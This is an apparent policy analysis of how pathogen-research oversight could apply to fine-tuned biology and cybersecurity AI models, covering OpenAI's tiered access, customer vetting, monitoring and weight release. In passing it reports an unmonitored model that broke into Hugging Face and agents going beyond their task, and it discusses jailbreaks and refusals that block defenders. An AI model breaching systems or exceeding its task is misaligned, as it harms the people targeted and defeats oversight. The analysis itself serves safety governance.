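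It is fairly easy to get better evidence of benefit than a benchmark provides. A trial of hazardous uplift is expensive and awkward because people have to attempt something resembling an attack, but a trial of benefit can use customers doing their ordinary work. Suppose a developer has approved 60 laboratories. It could give 30 of them, chosen at random, the tuned model and the other 30 the base model for three months, then compare how many experiments each group had to repeat. The second group would wait only three months for the tuned model, and the reviewer would have better evidence than the developer's own forecast.

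The amount of evidence required should depend on the hazard. For a model that adds little risk beyond that of its base model, a paired benchmark is probably enough. For a model rated Critical, it seems reasonable to expect a trial with real users, or a public record like the one Mozilla provided for GPT-6 Cyber.

### A less hazardous way to the same result

The fourth of the eight criteria required that no feasible, equally effective method pose less risk. This HHS criterion would probably change AI reviews the most, because a developer can usually train a model in several ways. The obvious alternatives to a fine-tuning proposal are to train on less hazardous data, connect the base model to a search tool, or build a model for a narrower task.

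In the following example, with invented figures, a developer wants an assistant for vaccine laboratories and tests four versions.

| Version | Useful laboratory work | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56% | 44% |
| Base model with a search tool | 61% | 46% |
| Tuned without virology data | 63% | 47% |
| Tuned with virology data | 64% | 53% |

Read literally, "equally efficacious" favours the last version, because 63% is not equal to 64%, so the developer would accept 6 extra points of hazard for 1 extra point of usefulness. Reviewers in dual-use research oversight could hardly avoid this problem, since nobody can measure two ways of studying a virus on the same scale. With paired tests, a reviewer can set a margin in advance. If the margin is 2 points, the version without virology data counts as equally good and the developer has to choose it.

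It won't always be easy to tell which of two datasets is more hazardous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for data about pathogens. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted. The next covers sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread faster, cause worse disease or escape immunity better. A reviewer could use the scale to ask whether data from a lower level would be enough.

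The levels are preliminary, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. The levels assume that a model learns abilities close to the content of its data, but several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The scale also suits models trained on genetic sequences better than language models tuned on laboratory notes, because a harmless notebook may teach the same troubleshooting as a dangerous one. For example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved most on unpublished laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. Leaving out hazardous data may have limited the risk from dangerous knowledge without doing much about the risk from general troubleshooting skill.

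A developer can log every search made with a search tool and remove documents from it later, whereas it can't easily remove a single fact from a model's weights. However, search helps little with skills nobody has written down, which are often the ones customers want.

Narrowing the task works best when customers need one result. A company that wants more stable vaccine proteins may be content with a model that only predicts stability. In cybersecurity, a developer can sometimes run the dangerous step itself. OpenAI did this in its Linux exercise, so the maintainers did not need a model that writes exploits. But companies that want to test private code may be unwilling to send it to OpenAI.

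The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends assessing safer alternatives before the research starts and throughout the project. The early assessment is especially valuable in fine-tuning because, once a developer has trained the more hazardous version, someone can steal it and managers will be reluctant to discard it.

### From one investigator to thousands of users

Under the fifth criterion, HHS considered whether the investigator and the institution had a "demonstrated capacity and commitment" to work safely and to respond quickly to accidents and security breaches. Because these had to be "demonstrated", past conduct counted as well as promises. For an AI developer, a reviewer would look at how it protects its weights and monitors its models, and what it did after earlier incidents. OpenAI's record includes both the unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face and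 the stricter monitoring that followed.

In a pathogen project, the investigator and her staff do the hazardous work themselves in a laboratory that inspectors can visit, whereas with a tuned model the customers do it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 50 experts, several participants noted that biosecurity frameworks tend to assume that only a few well-resourced institutions have dangerous capabilities. General AI models undermine that assumption, as do specialised models with many users.

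A developer can have far more approved users than a laboratory has staff. Suppose that one person in 10,000 with access would misuse it or lose control of an account. A laboratory with 20 staff would expect 0.002 such people, so careful hiring is nearly enough. A developer with 40,000 approved users would expect four, so it needs safeguards that still work after a bad user has gained access, such as logging and limits on what each account can do.

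*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, recommends tying access to verified users and purposes and adding dual-use review by the user's institution. It also warns that human review can become perfunctory. A developer can check that a user works at a university, but the user's purpose is harder to verify, and their colleagues are much better placed to know whether a request fits the project.

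The 2026 policy requires institutions that propose federally funded research with gain-of-function potential to have a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. The committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following their safety plan. A developer could offer its most permissive biology model only to institutions with a review committee and have the committee approve each project. Small companies would struggle to form such a committee. Most committee members have never judged a transcript of a conversation with a model, so they would need training and some access to the logs.

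Reporting duties would also transfer easily. Researchers must tell the funding agency if their aims or key staff change during a project, and must stop work and report within 24 hours if the project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. Developers could write similar duties into customer contracts, though the sanctions would be weaker. A customer who breaks the contract may lose an account, while a federally funded researcher who fails to report can lose federal funding for up to five years.

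### Releasing weights as a form of publication

The sixth criterion dealt with the risk that a published paper would teach someone how to repeat a dangerous experiment. During the bird flu dispute, restrictions on publishing lasted a few months, until the researchers had revised the work. An editor can remove a paragraph of methods and leave the main finding intact. The nearest equivalent for a tuned model is the decision on whether to publish its weights, but the skill cannot be removed in the same way because it is spread through all of them.

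Some reviewers may require a developer to leave dangerous data out of training, but this does not work reliably once the model's weights are public. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model of genomes whose developers excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned it on such viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues report a similar experiment on a later model, Evo 2. After fine-tuning on viruses that infect humans, the model was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

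A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall released weights, so waiting before open release is valuable. In another example with invented figures, suppose that over ten years open release would save 5 more lives a year than hosted access. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the model is more dangerous than it looks, in which case open release would cause 20 deaths a year.

- If the developer releases the weights now, the expected result is 50 lives saved minus 40 lost (20% of 200), or a net gain of 10.
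- If it keeps the model hosted for a year, learns whether the model is dangerous, and releases the weights only if it is safe, the expected gain is 80% of 45, or 36.

Releasing now looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is more than three times as good. The calculation optimistically assumes that a year of hosted use would reveal the danger. If the developer learned nothing in that year, waiting would only lose a year of benefits. A reviewer should therefore ask what the developer expects to learn during the delay, and by what date.

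Supporters of open models reasonably object to such criteria. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that strict rules could obstruct the online publication of models and that less established research teams would find it hardest to comply. Scientists also need weights to reproduce one another's results. As a partial remedy, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest controlling the few datasets an attacker would need for hazardous fine-tuning. If those were hard to get, developers could publish more models with less worry. Dataset controls would not help with a model that had already learned the hazardous skill.

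For a domain-tuned model in a hazardous field, the decision to release the weights should be separate from the decision to offer the model at all. A developer could meet the criteria for hosted use and still fail the criterion for releasing weights. That criterion also applies to test results, because a detailed hazard test can guide attackers. Some companies withhold their biosecurity tests for this reason, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

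### What does not carry over

Dual-use research oversight reviewed one experiment at a time. A researcher proposed a specific change to a specific virus to answer a specific question, and experts could judge whether a dangerous result was likely. The developer of a fine-tuned model can describe its training but not the thousands of things customers will ask for, and the breadth of the base model makes those requests even harder to predict. Reviewing the training proposal is still worthwhile, but the review has to continue once the model is in use.

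Physical containment also works poorly for AI models. A dangerous virus stays in its sealed laboratory unless someone carries it out, by accident or on purpose, and more samples have to be grown. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them perfectly in hours. Sandboxes and secure servers give a developer some containment before release, but once customers can use the model, its answers leave the developer's control as soon as it produces them. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends combining safeguards on models with checks at the point where a digital design becomes physical, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. According to Nextgov, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

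HHS could require researchers to test whether existing medicines work against an altered pathogen. A useful parallel in cybersecurity would be to require a working fix for each flaw before anyone outside learns about it. Biology models have no comparable condition, because nobody can prepare a treatment for every agent a customer might ask about.

The seventh criterion relied on public money. HHS could attach conditions to a grant and stop paying if the researcher broke them, but the largest AI developers depend on private capital. The government faces the same limit in biology, where the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it. According to the policy's text, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take legislation. Binding conditions on AI developers have to come from laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53,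 or from government contracts.

If a university laboratory uses a federal grant to tune an open-weight model on virology data, the funder could easily require a review first. The 2026 policy does not require one, since the work is purely computational.

Lists of named pathogens also fail as a criterion for reviewing models, because the skill of rescuing a failed virus culture is the same whether or not the virus is listed. The 15 agents in the 2012 policy gave researchers a clear rule, and lists remain useful for deciding who may buy or ship an organism. But the US government dropped the list in its 2026 policy, which defines dangerous research by what an experiment would achieve. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that most of the seven outcomes in the new definition go back to the Fink report. They include making an agent more harmful or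 transmissible, defeating immunity or treatment, widening the range of hosts and recreating an extinct pathogen.

### Capabilities in place of lists

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, PLOS Computational Biology, 2025) is the most developed attempt to turn this experience into tests for AI. It starts from the categories of dual-use research that scientists and officials had already identified, and gives examples of AI capabilities that correspond to each. Officials worried about experiments that make a virus spread more easily, for example, so a tester would check whether a model can predict or design changes with that effect.

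Most of these capabilities were still emerging when the paper was written. It described only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, as fully realised and validated.

Since no developer can test for every possible misuse, Pannu and colleagues would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. They reason that a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after an attack, while the harm from a toxin or a non-contagious germ is limited, however terrible. They would test models before release, with methods suited to each type of model, and decide beforehand which score leads to which safeguard. Because making a dangerous virus to check a model's design would itself be risky, they would use harmless substitutes to test the same skill.

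In their 2024 version, they had also criticised a common question in AI testing, whether a model helps someone plan a biological weapons attack. They found it ambiguous and too narrow, partly because it leaves out accidents, such as a well-meaning laboratory using a capable model to make something dangerous by mistake.

These recommendations support some of OpenAI's choices for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The model's troubleshooting tests measure general laboratory skill without relying on a list of pathogens, and OpenAI set levels of concern beforehand. The recommendations also expose a gap, because none of the six hazard tests directly measures whether the model can predict changes that would make a virus more transmissible or better at escaping immunity. This omission follows from OpenAI's threat model, because its High threshold concerns novices making known threats, which is a different danger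 from an expert customer with a design tool.

The priority on pandemics is debatable because non-contagious attacks are probably easier for a novice. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed people and disrupted the US postal system without any contagion. A reviewer who tested only for pandemic capabilities could miss the attacks that a weak model makes more likely. Pannu and colleagues accept that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more common risks. Their order of priority makes sense when testing time is short, but a developer with OpenAI's resources can test for both.

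Capability tests may also be too limited to rely on this heavily. At the Federation's roundtable, participants complained that testing lags well behind the models. One noted that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Others pointed out that people combine models with search, design software and automated laboratories, so testing one model alone may understate what a user can do. These objections suggest that a passed capability test should count as evidence only for a limited time. They don't favour a return to lists, which would be even slower to change.

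Grinbaum and Adomaitis applied NSABB's seven categories more broadly, to language models in general. "Disrupts immunity" becomes the failure of AI-text detectors to keep up with the models, and a wider host range becomes cheaper access for attackers. The comparison is ingenious, but too loose for a reviewer to use in deciding which model to stop. The PLOS paper avoids this by staying within biology. Cybersecurity reviewers would have to derive their categories from their own field's experience.

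### How the old reviews worked out

HHS applied its eight criteria to four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a summary from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency. NIH had funded two of them after a scientific review in 2013, but the money went to other research during the funding pause. NIH referred both to HHS in 2018, and HHS cleared them on condition that the researchers changed the work to lower the risks and raise the benefits. NIH released the money in 2019. NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and HHS judged the dangerous parts of both unacceptable. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but none of the 2024 one.

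The reviewers changed two projects and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. This is an argument for reviewing AI projects with an independent committee that can refuse them, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do.

The count of four projects is harder to interpret. HHS saw only the projects that a funding agency referred, and the agency relied heavily on what researchers wrote in their proposals. Perhaps only four met the definition in seven years, or perhaps researchers and officials overlooked others. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS did not publish the projects that agencies had decided not to refer. PharmaNewsIntel reported that NSABB's working groups recommended federal review for a wider range of research on transmissible pathogens.

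Vague wording made self-reporting worse. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe guidelines that told scientists to consider "credible" or "plausible" scenarios, and even "highly unlikely but still credible" ones, across fourteen kinds of damage. Working biologists could do little with such instructions. The phrases that trigger AI reviews, "significant" capability gains and "substantially modified" models, are similarly vague, and the person interpreting them usually works for the company that wants to release the model. If AI reviews follow the same pattern, too few will take place, though those that do may be quite good.

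Secrecy also kept people from learning from the decisions. HHS did not publish its reviewers' names or reasoning, and it withheld the details of the 2024 proposal because nobody funded it. Other researchers would have learned the most from the rejected projects. AI developers publish more about their tests than HHS did about its projects, but they rarely describe models they decided not to release or the arguments within their review committees.

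Slow review is another problem. The first two projects lost their gain-of-function funding in the pause announced in October 2014 and did not get it back until 2019. The 2026 policy sets a target of 90 days for ordinary reviews and 30 for urgent ones. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June 2026 and GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, so a 90-day review would have taken up most of the time between the two releases. A committee reviewing AI models would have to start its review during training.

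The government has tried to make self-reporting more reliable. Researchers must now state in writing whether their project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the answer is no, and they can lose federal funding for false statements. The new review body will publish its members' names and an annual report. It may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. At that maximum rate, an institution that files four false "no" answers has a 68% chance of an audit of at least one (1 − 0.75⁴).

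Random audits would suit fine-tuned models well. A developer would list every tuned version it decided not to review afresh, with a sentence explaining each decision, and outsiders would test a random quarter of them. Embedded assessors could do this if their agreements allowed it. Nobody would need to define a "significant" change perfectly in advance, since the sample would show how often the developer had judged wrongly.

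## Conditions that lower the risk before approval

A reviewer who has doubts about a fine-tuned model can still approve it with conditions, as HHS did with two of its pathogen projects. The conditions can cover the training data, the requests the model answers, who may use it, how their work is monitored, and the developer's right to revoke their access. All of these conditions burden honest users to some degree. The reviewer has to judge them together because a developer can loosen one and tighten another.

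### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Evo 2 is an openly published model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute and its academic partners. They trained it on genomes from every branch of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. As they intended, the released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

The exclusion also covers a lot of harmless work. Gene therapists use mild viruses that infect human cells to carry genes into patients, and plant breeders study viruses that attack wheat. A narrower exclusion, limited to the most dangerous levels of pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, would affect these researchers less, but someone would have to classify the data first.

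Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, excluded cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the exclusion removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

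A fall of 9.5 points may still matter more than it seems. If an attack needed ten steps as hard as these test tasks, and every step had to work the first time, the chance of success would fall from 37% (0.905¹⁰) to 12% (0.81¹⁰). Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the true effect is probably smaller. Defenders who use Kimi to test their own systems also lose its help with these tasks. Further training can partly reverse an exclusion in an open-weight model.

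### Choosing what the model answers

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions but still decline malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a little more cautious, refusing 9.4% of a set of biorisk questions compared with 1.8% for its predecessor, according to Infobae.

Honest and malicious users can still send the same prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), which announced the company's first vetting programme for security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code".

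OpenAI showed in May how its models' answers change with the user's level of access. When asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner that finds affected versions. For an approved defender, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the attack against a named live website, GPT-5.5 declined even for approved defenders, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it. Nothing in the request showed that the user owned the website, so OpenAI was relying entirely on what it knew about the customer.

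An example from August is harder to defend. The user asked for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a method, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders refused. Professional testers use such programs to show clients what an intruder could take. But websites use cookies to remember who has logged in, so the program is also useful for taking over other people's accounts.

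A developer can also send some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that the safeguards on its general model Claude Fable 5 would do this. Honest users then get some help, though perhaps not enough for difficult work.

Refusals also take work to maintain, because users look for jailbreaks, wordings that get the model to answer requests it should decline. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. Vetting users reduces the number of people who can try jailbreaks.

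### What an organisation must show to use GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States and later opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. The application has several steps, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out:

1. A member with authority to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the research and the intended use.
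2. OpenAI reviews the application. It checks that the applicant has a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it.
3. Companies and other non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should catch front companies. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work in biosecurity, public health and biodefence.
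4. A verified owner or administrator of the organisation accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.

The customer must then limit access to staff who need the model, train them, guard against insider threats and end access for people who no longer need it. Infobae reported that customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. This review protects against the model's mistakes as well as misuse, but it slows the work.

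OpenAI has two tiers of approval. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Research includes the stronger GPT-Rosalind-6 and needs a further review. OpenAI monitors Research customers less strictly than Discovery customers, which gives them more privacy.

An approved GPT-Rosalind customer may not share credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders, so a small software company can't use it in a tool it sells to hospitals. Approval of one university department doesn't cover the others. These limits make it easier to trace misuse to a responsible organisation, but a research project that spans several universities may need several approvals.

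The review's weakness is that "credible" and "suitable" leave OpenAI a great deal of discretion. OpenAI also evaluates the customer organisation much more closely than its individual scientists, and largely trusts the organisation to choose them.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began in February with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to reduce interruptions from the safeguards, and teams that needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security, and the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. By May the programme had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group protecting critical infrastructure.

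In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels under the name Daybreak. It published the share of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, that its models completed at each level.

| Access | Model | Intended work | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level guardrails | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | 2.0% |
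| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Developing exploits and authorised break-in tests | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | The same | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue hardly changes this score because the test consists of requests that the model itself declines. It helps with routine defensive work that OpenAI's filters used to block, but the test doesn't measure that work. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous still has to apply for Daybreak Red.

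Both tiers require identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. Since September, individual members have also had to use a hardware security key, a small device used to prove who is logging in. IBTimes Australia reported that, for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation and limits requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure. By default, requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks.

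Some useful protections are still only recommendations. OpenAI advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments away from live systems, and strongly encourages a mode in which a second check reviews risky actions before they happen. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, praised this advice but noted that enforcement depends on the customer's infrastructure. A reviewer could make isolation a condition of Daybreak Red. Customers would need some time to set it up, but it would limit the damage from a careless user or an agent that goes beyond its task.

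### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large increase in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations it selected so that they could secure their software. This approach was narrower than that of OpenAI, which publishes entry requirements and invites applications.

OpenAI says no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's cybersecurity plan rules out both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest models to a few selected organisations. In practice, the two companies' approaches have been closer than this suggests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to select Daybreak Red customers, though it planned to extend access to all approved ones within weeks.

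The choice between broad access and a short list of users depends partly on whether a model is more useful for finding flaws or for exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Wide access to such a model adds a clear hazard for an uncertain benefit, so a short list is reasonable. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 because its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, though it warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink. By November, GPT-6 Cyber was writing working exploits for hundreds of Linux flaws, which weakens the argument for broad access to the newest model.

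A short list of partners let Anthropic watch them closely, but software makers it hadn't chosen had to wait, and many of the flaws in their products went unfixed in the meantime.

### Vetted customers in place of real-time blocking

For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI gave up real-time blocking of suspicious answers and many of the refusals. To compensate, it vetted the customers, wrote security duties into their contracts and looked for misuse afterwards.

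To illustrate the case for this exchange with invented numbers, suppose that users send 200,000 biology requests a day and that a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of honest ones.

| | Public model | Vetted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests a day | 200 | 2 |
| Malicious requests stopped | 190 | 1.9 |
| Honest requests stopped | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Honest requests stopped per malicious one | about 11 | about 1,050 |

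Vetting makes malicious requests rarer but doesn't make the filter more accurate, so nearly everyone the filter stops is a legitimate scientist. Removing the filter would spare those scientists 2,000 interruptions a day, but it would also let through 1.9 malicious requests a day that the filter now stops. If a single answer could contribute to a pandemic, the 2,000 interruptions may be justified.

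Later monitoring is meant to reduce that danger. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, signs of trouble in an account or organisation, information from customers and, where available, review by specialists. It also looks for work that no longer fits the purpose it approved. In the example, reviewing 2,000 flagged honest requests a day would take about 21 full-time reviewers if each flag took five minutes. Reviewing accounts instead would take less time, because an honest virologist may trigger one flag a week, while someone assembling a weapon would probably trigger many related ones.

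The exchange fits OpenAI's threat model fairly well. Its High threshold in biology concerns novices, and a novice working alone would struggle to pass as a research institute with a governance structure. The exchange protects much less well against an expert inside an approved laboratory. Later monitoring is also less useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because it may interrupt a cyberattack, which usually takes many steps, but a biologist who has read a useful answer can keep it. The remaining refusals of weapons requests therefore have to be reliable. A reviewer could reasonably ask OpenAI to keep real-time blocking for a short list of the most dangerous procedures, which would inconvenience few customers.

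Monitoring also reduces customers' confidentiality, but giving them more privacy limits what OpenAI can investigate afterwards. A drug company's questions may reveal an unpatented compound, and the company may prefer that OpenAI keep no record of them. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself turn on zero data retention, a setting under which OpenAI keeps no records of requests.

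### Withdrawing access

OpenAI can respond to a problem with a GPT-Rosalind customer by adding monitoring, asking for information, narrowing the customer's access, requiring the customer to fix a security problem or revoking access. This range is useful because a laboratory that forgot to remove a former employee's account deserves a milder response than one trying to make a weapon.

Revoking a customer's access can't recover a protocol or program they have already copied, so its value depends on how quickly it happens. OpenAI set a target of raising an alarm within 30 minutes for its own training runs, but the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card has no such target for customers. A reviewer could set one, such as examining serious flags within a day, and require the developer to test whether it meets the target by planting suspicious requests in its own logs.

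An honest laboratory that loses access may have to stop halfway through a study. Developers can reduce this harm by suspending the user involved before suspending the whole organisation, and by giving the laboratory a quick way to explain itself. Otherwise, scientists may avoid legitimate questions for fear of triggering a review.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Checking customers doesn't help if a criminal logs in as one of them. If each of n accounts has a chance q of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets into at least one is

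1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If thieves take over 1 account in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000. If hardware keys cut the rate tenfold, the chance with 5,000 accounts falls to 39%. This is a good reason to use hardware keys and keep customer lists short.

Hardware keys work well against fake login pages, because the device won't respond to the wrong website. They work less well once a user has logged in, because a thief can sometimes copy the login cookies from the user's computer. OpenAI's rule about approved networks helps here, because a copied session won't work outside those networks if the rule covers it. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. These measures are a small burden for a company with a security team and a larger one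 for a freelancer who travels.

Insiders are harder to guard against because their credentials and employer are genuine. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. OpenAI's checks on organisations would not have stopped such a person, who might have had a good reason to use its biodefence route. OpenAI requires customers to control insider risk but can't easily see how well they do so, so a review committee at the customer's own institution is worth the administrative work.

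### Laboratories and countries left out

Large organisations find it easier to satisfy all these conditions. Amgen and Moderna were early customers of GPT-Rosalind, and the IT department at Washington University in St. Louis arranged a dedicated workspace for the university's researchers. A laboratory of four people may work just as carefully but have no administrator or compliance officer.

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) offered qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace managed by OpenAI. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the Rosalind Academic Plan, under which the head of a laboratory can apply directly. Successful laboratories get up to 30 free places for up to 12 months, according to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной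 модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

The plan addresses the complaint about cost well, at least for a year. But it covers only American universities, lacks access through the API (the interface that lets other software call the model) and doesn't automatically include the privacy protections of an Enterprise contract. A Nigerian university laboratory studying Lassa fever, which is common in West Africa, would have to apply as an institution and pay.

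Wealthy governments can negotiate with AI developers for help. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's announcement, lists up to £200 million more in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share includes trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for approved developers and government partners working on defence against disease. A poorer country may need such help more during an outbreak, so a reviewer could ask the developer to plan emergency access for public health agencies there.

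Cybersecurity has a similar gap. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on receive a flood of reports about flaws. OpenAI has provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects and says it now uses a significant amount of computing to find and patch flaws for free. This helps find flaws, but a volunteer still has to check each patch. Paying maintainers for that time might do more for security than giving them access to another model.

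### Defenders who face open-weight models

Some security researchers say that limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models, and they have a strong point. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November 2026, and the model had scored 81% on the hacking test even though attack material had been excluded.

The breach at Hugging Face showed that refusals can hurt the victim of an attack. According to Goller, the company's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident, and he said Daybreak Blue would fix this. Responders have to analyse malicious code and reconstruct what an intruder did, and those requests can easily look like an attack. Applying for approval during an emergency could delay the response, so organisations that run important systems should get approval beforehand.

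OpenAI replies that Daybreak Blue handles most defensive work and that people who need more can apply for Red. These are reasonable answers for an established security company, but an independent researcher who fails the Red checks still has a weaker tool than some criminals.

It would make sense to compare each tier's refusals with what the best open-weight model does once its safeguards are removed. Refusing a verified defender help that any attacker can get from a downloaded model prevents little harm and slows the defence. Restrictions are much more valuable for skills that no open model has, such as writing the Linux exploits that GPT-6 Cyber produced but GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A reviewer would need to repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appears, and then relax the refusals that no longer hold attackers back.

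## Recording and accepting the residual risk

Customer checks, refusals and monitoring lower the risk of a fine-tuned model but do not eliminate it. Accepting the residual risk means that someone decides to release the model anyway, records the decision and answers for the consequences. The alternatives are to change the model, add safeguards, narrow the release or cancel it. There can be good reasons to accept a large risk, and a written record lets other people judge those reasons later.

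When an executive accepts the risk of a biology model, most of that risk falls on people who have never heard of the model. Weapons engineers, government security officials and makers of medical devices have faced versions of this problem for decades and have established rules about who may accept a risk and when.

### Weapons, computer systems and medical devices

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, engineers grade each hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is. The two grades together give a risk level.

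| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Higher risks need a more senior signature. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, the executive above several programmes can accept a Serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a High one. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. OpenAI's framework does not require a more senior decision-maker for higher risks, since the chief executive or a delegate decides on both High and Critical models. OpenAI could have the board's safety committee sign for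 Critical models instead.

The grid suits AI badly. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause one death or a $10 million loss, so a fatal lorry accident and a pandemic belong in the same row. In the earlier invented example, restricted release raised the yearly chance of a million-death pandemic by 2 in 10 million. The standard's guide figures class anything below one in a million as improbable, so the risk would be Medium and a programme manager could accept it. A developer that borrowed the grid would need to add several rows at the top for larger disasters.

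The standard uses a better method for software, because engineers can't estimate a new program's failure rate from past data. They combine the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has over dangerous equipment to determine how thoroughly they must test it. A biology model that runs laboratory robots would need more testing than one that only answers questions, even if both were equally capable.

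US government agencies follow a process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before they put a computer system into use. A senior official receives the security plan, an assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses, with the planned repair, resources and deadline for each. The official can either refuse or sign an authorisation to operate that sets conditions and either an end date or continuous monitoring.

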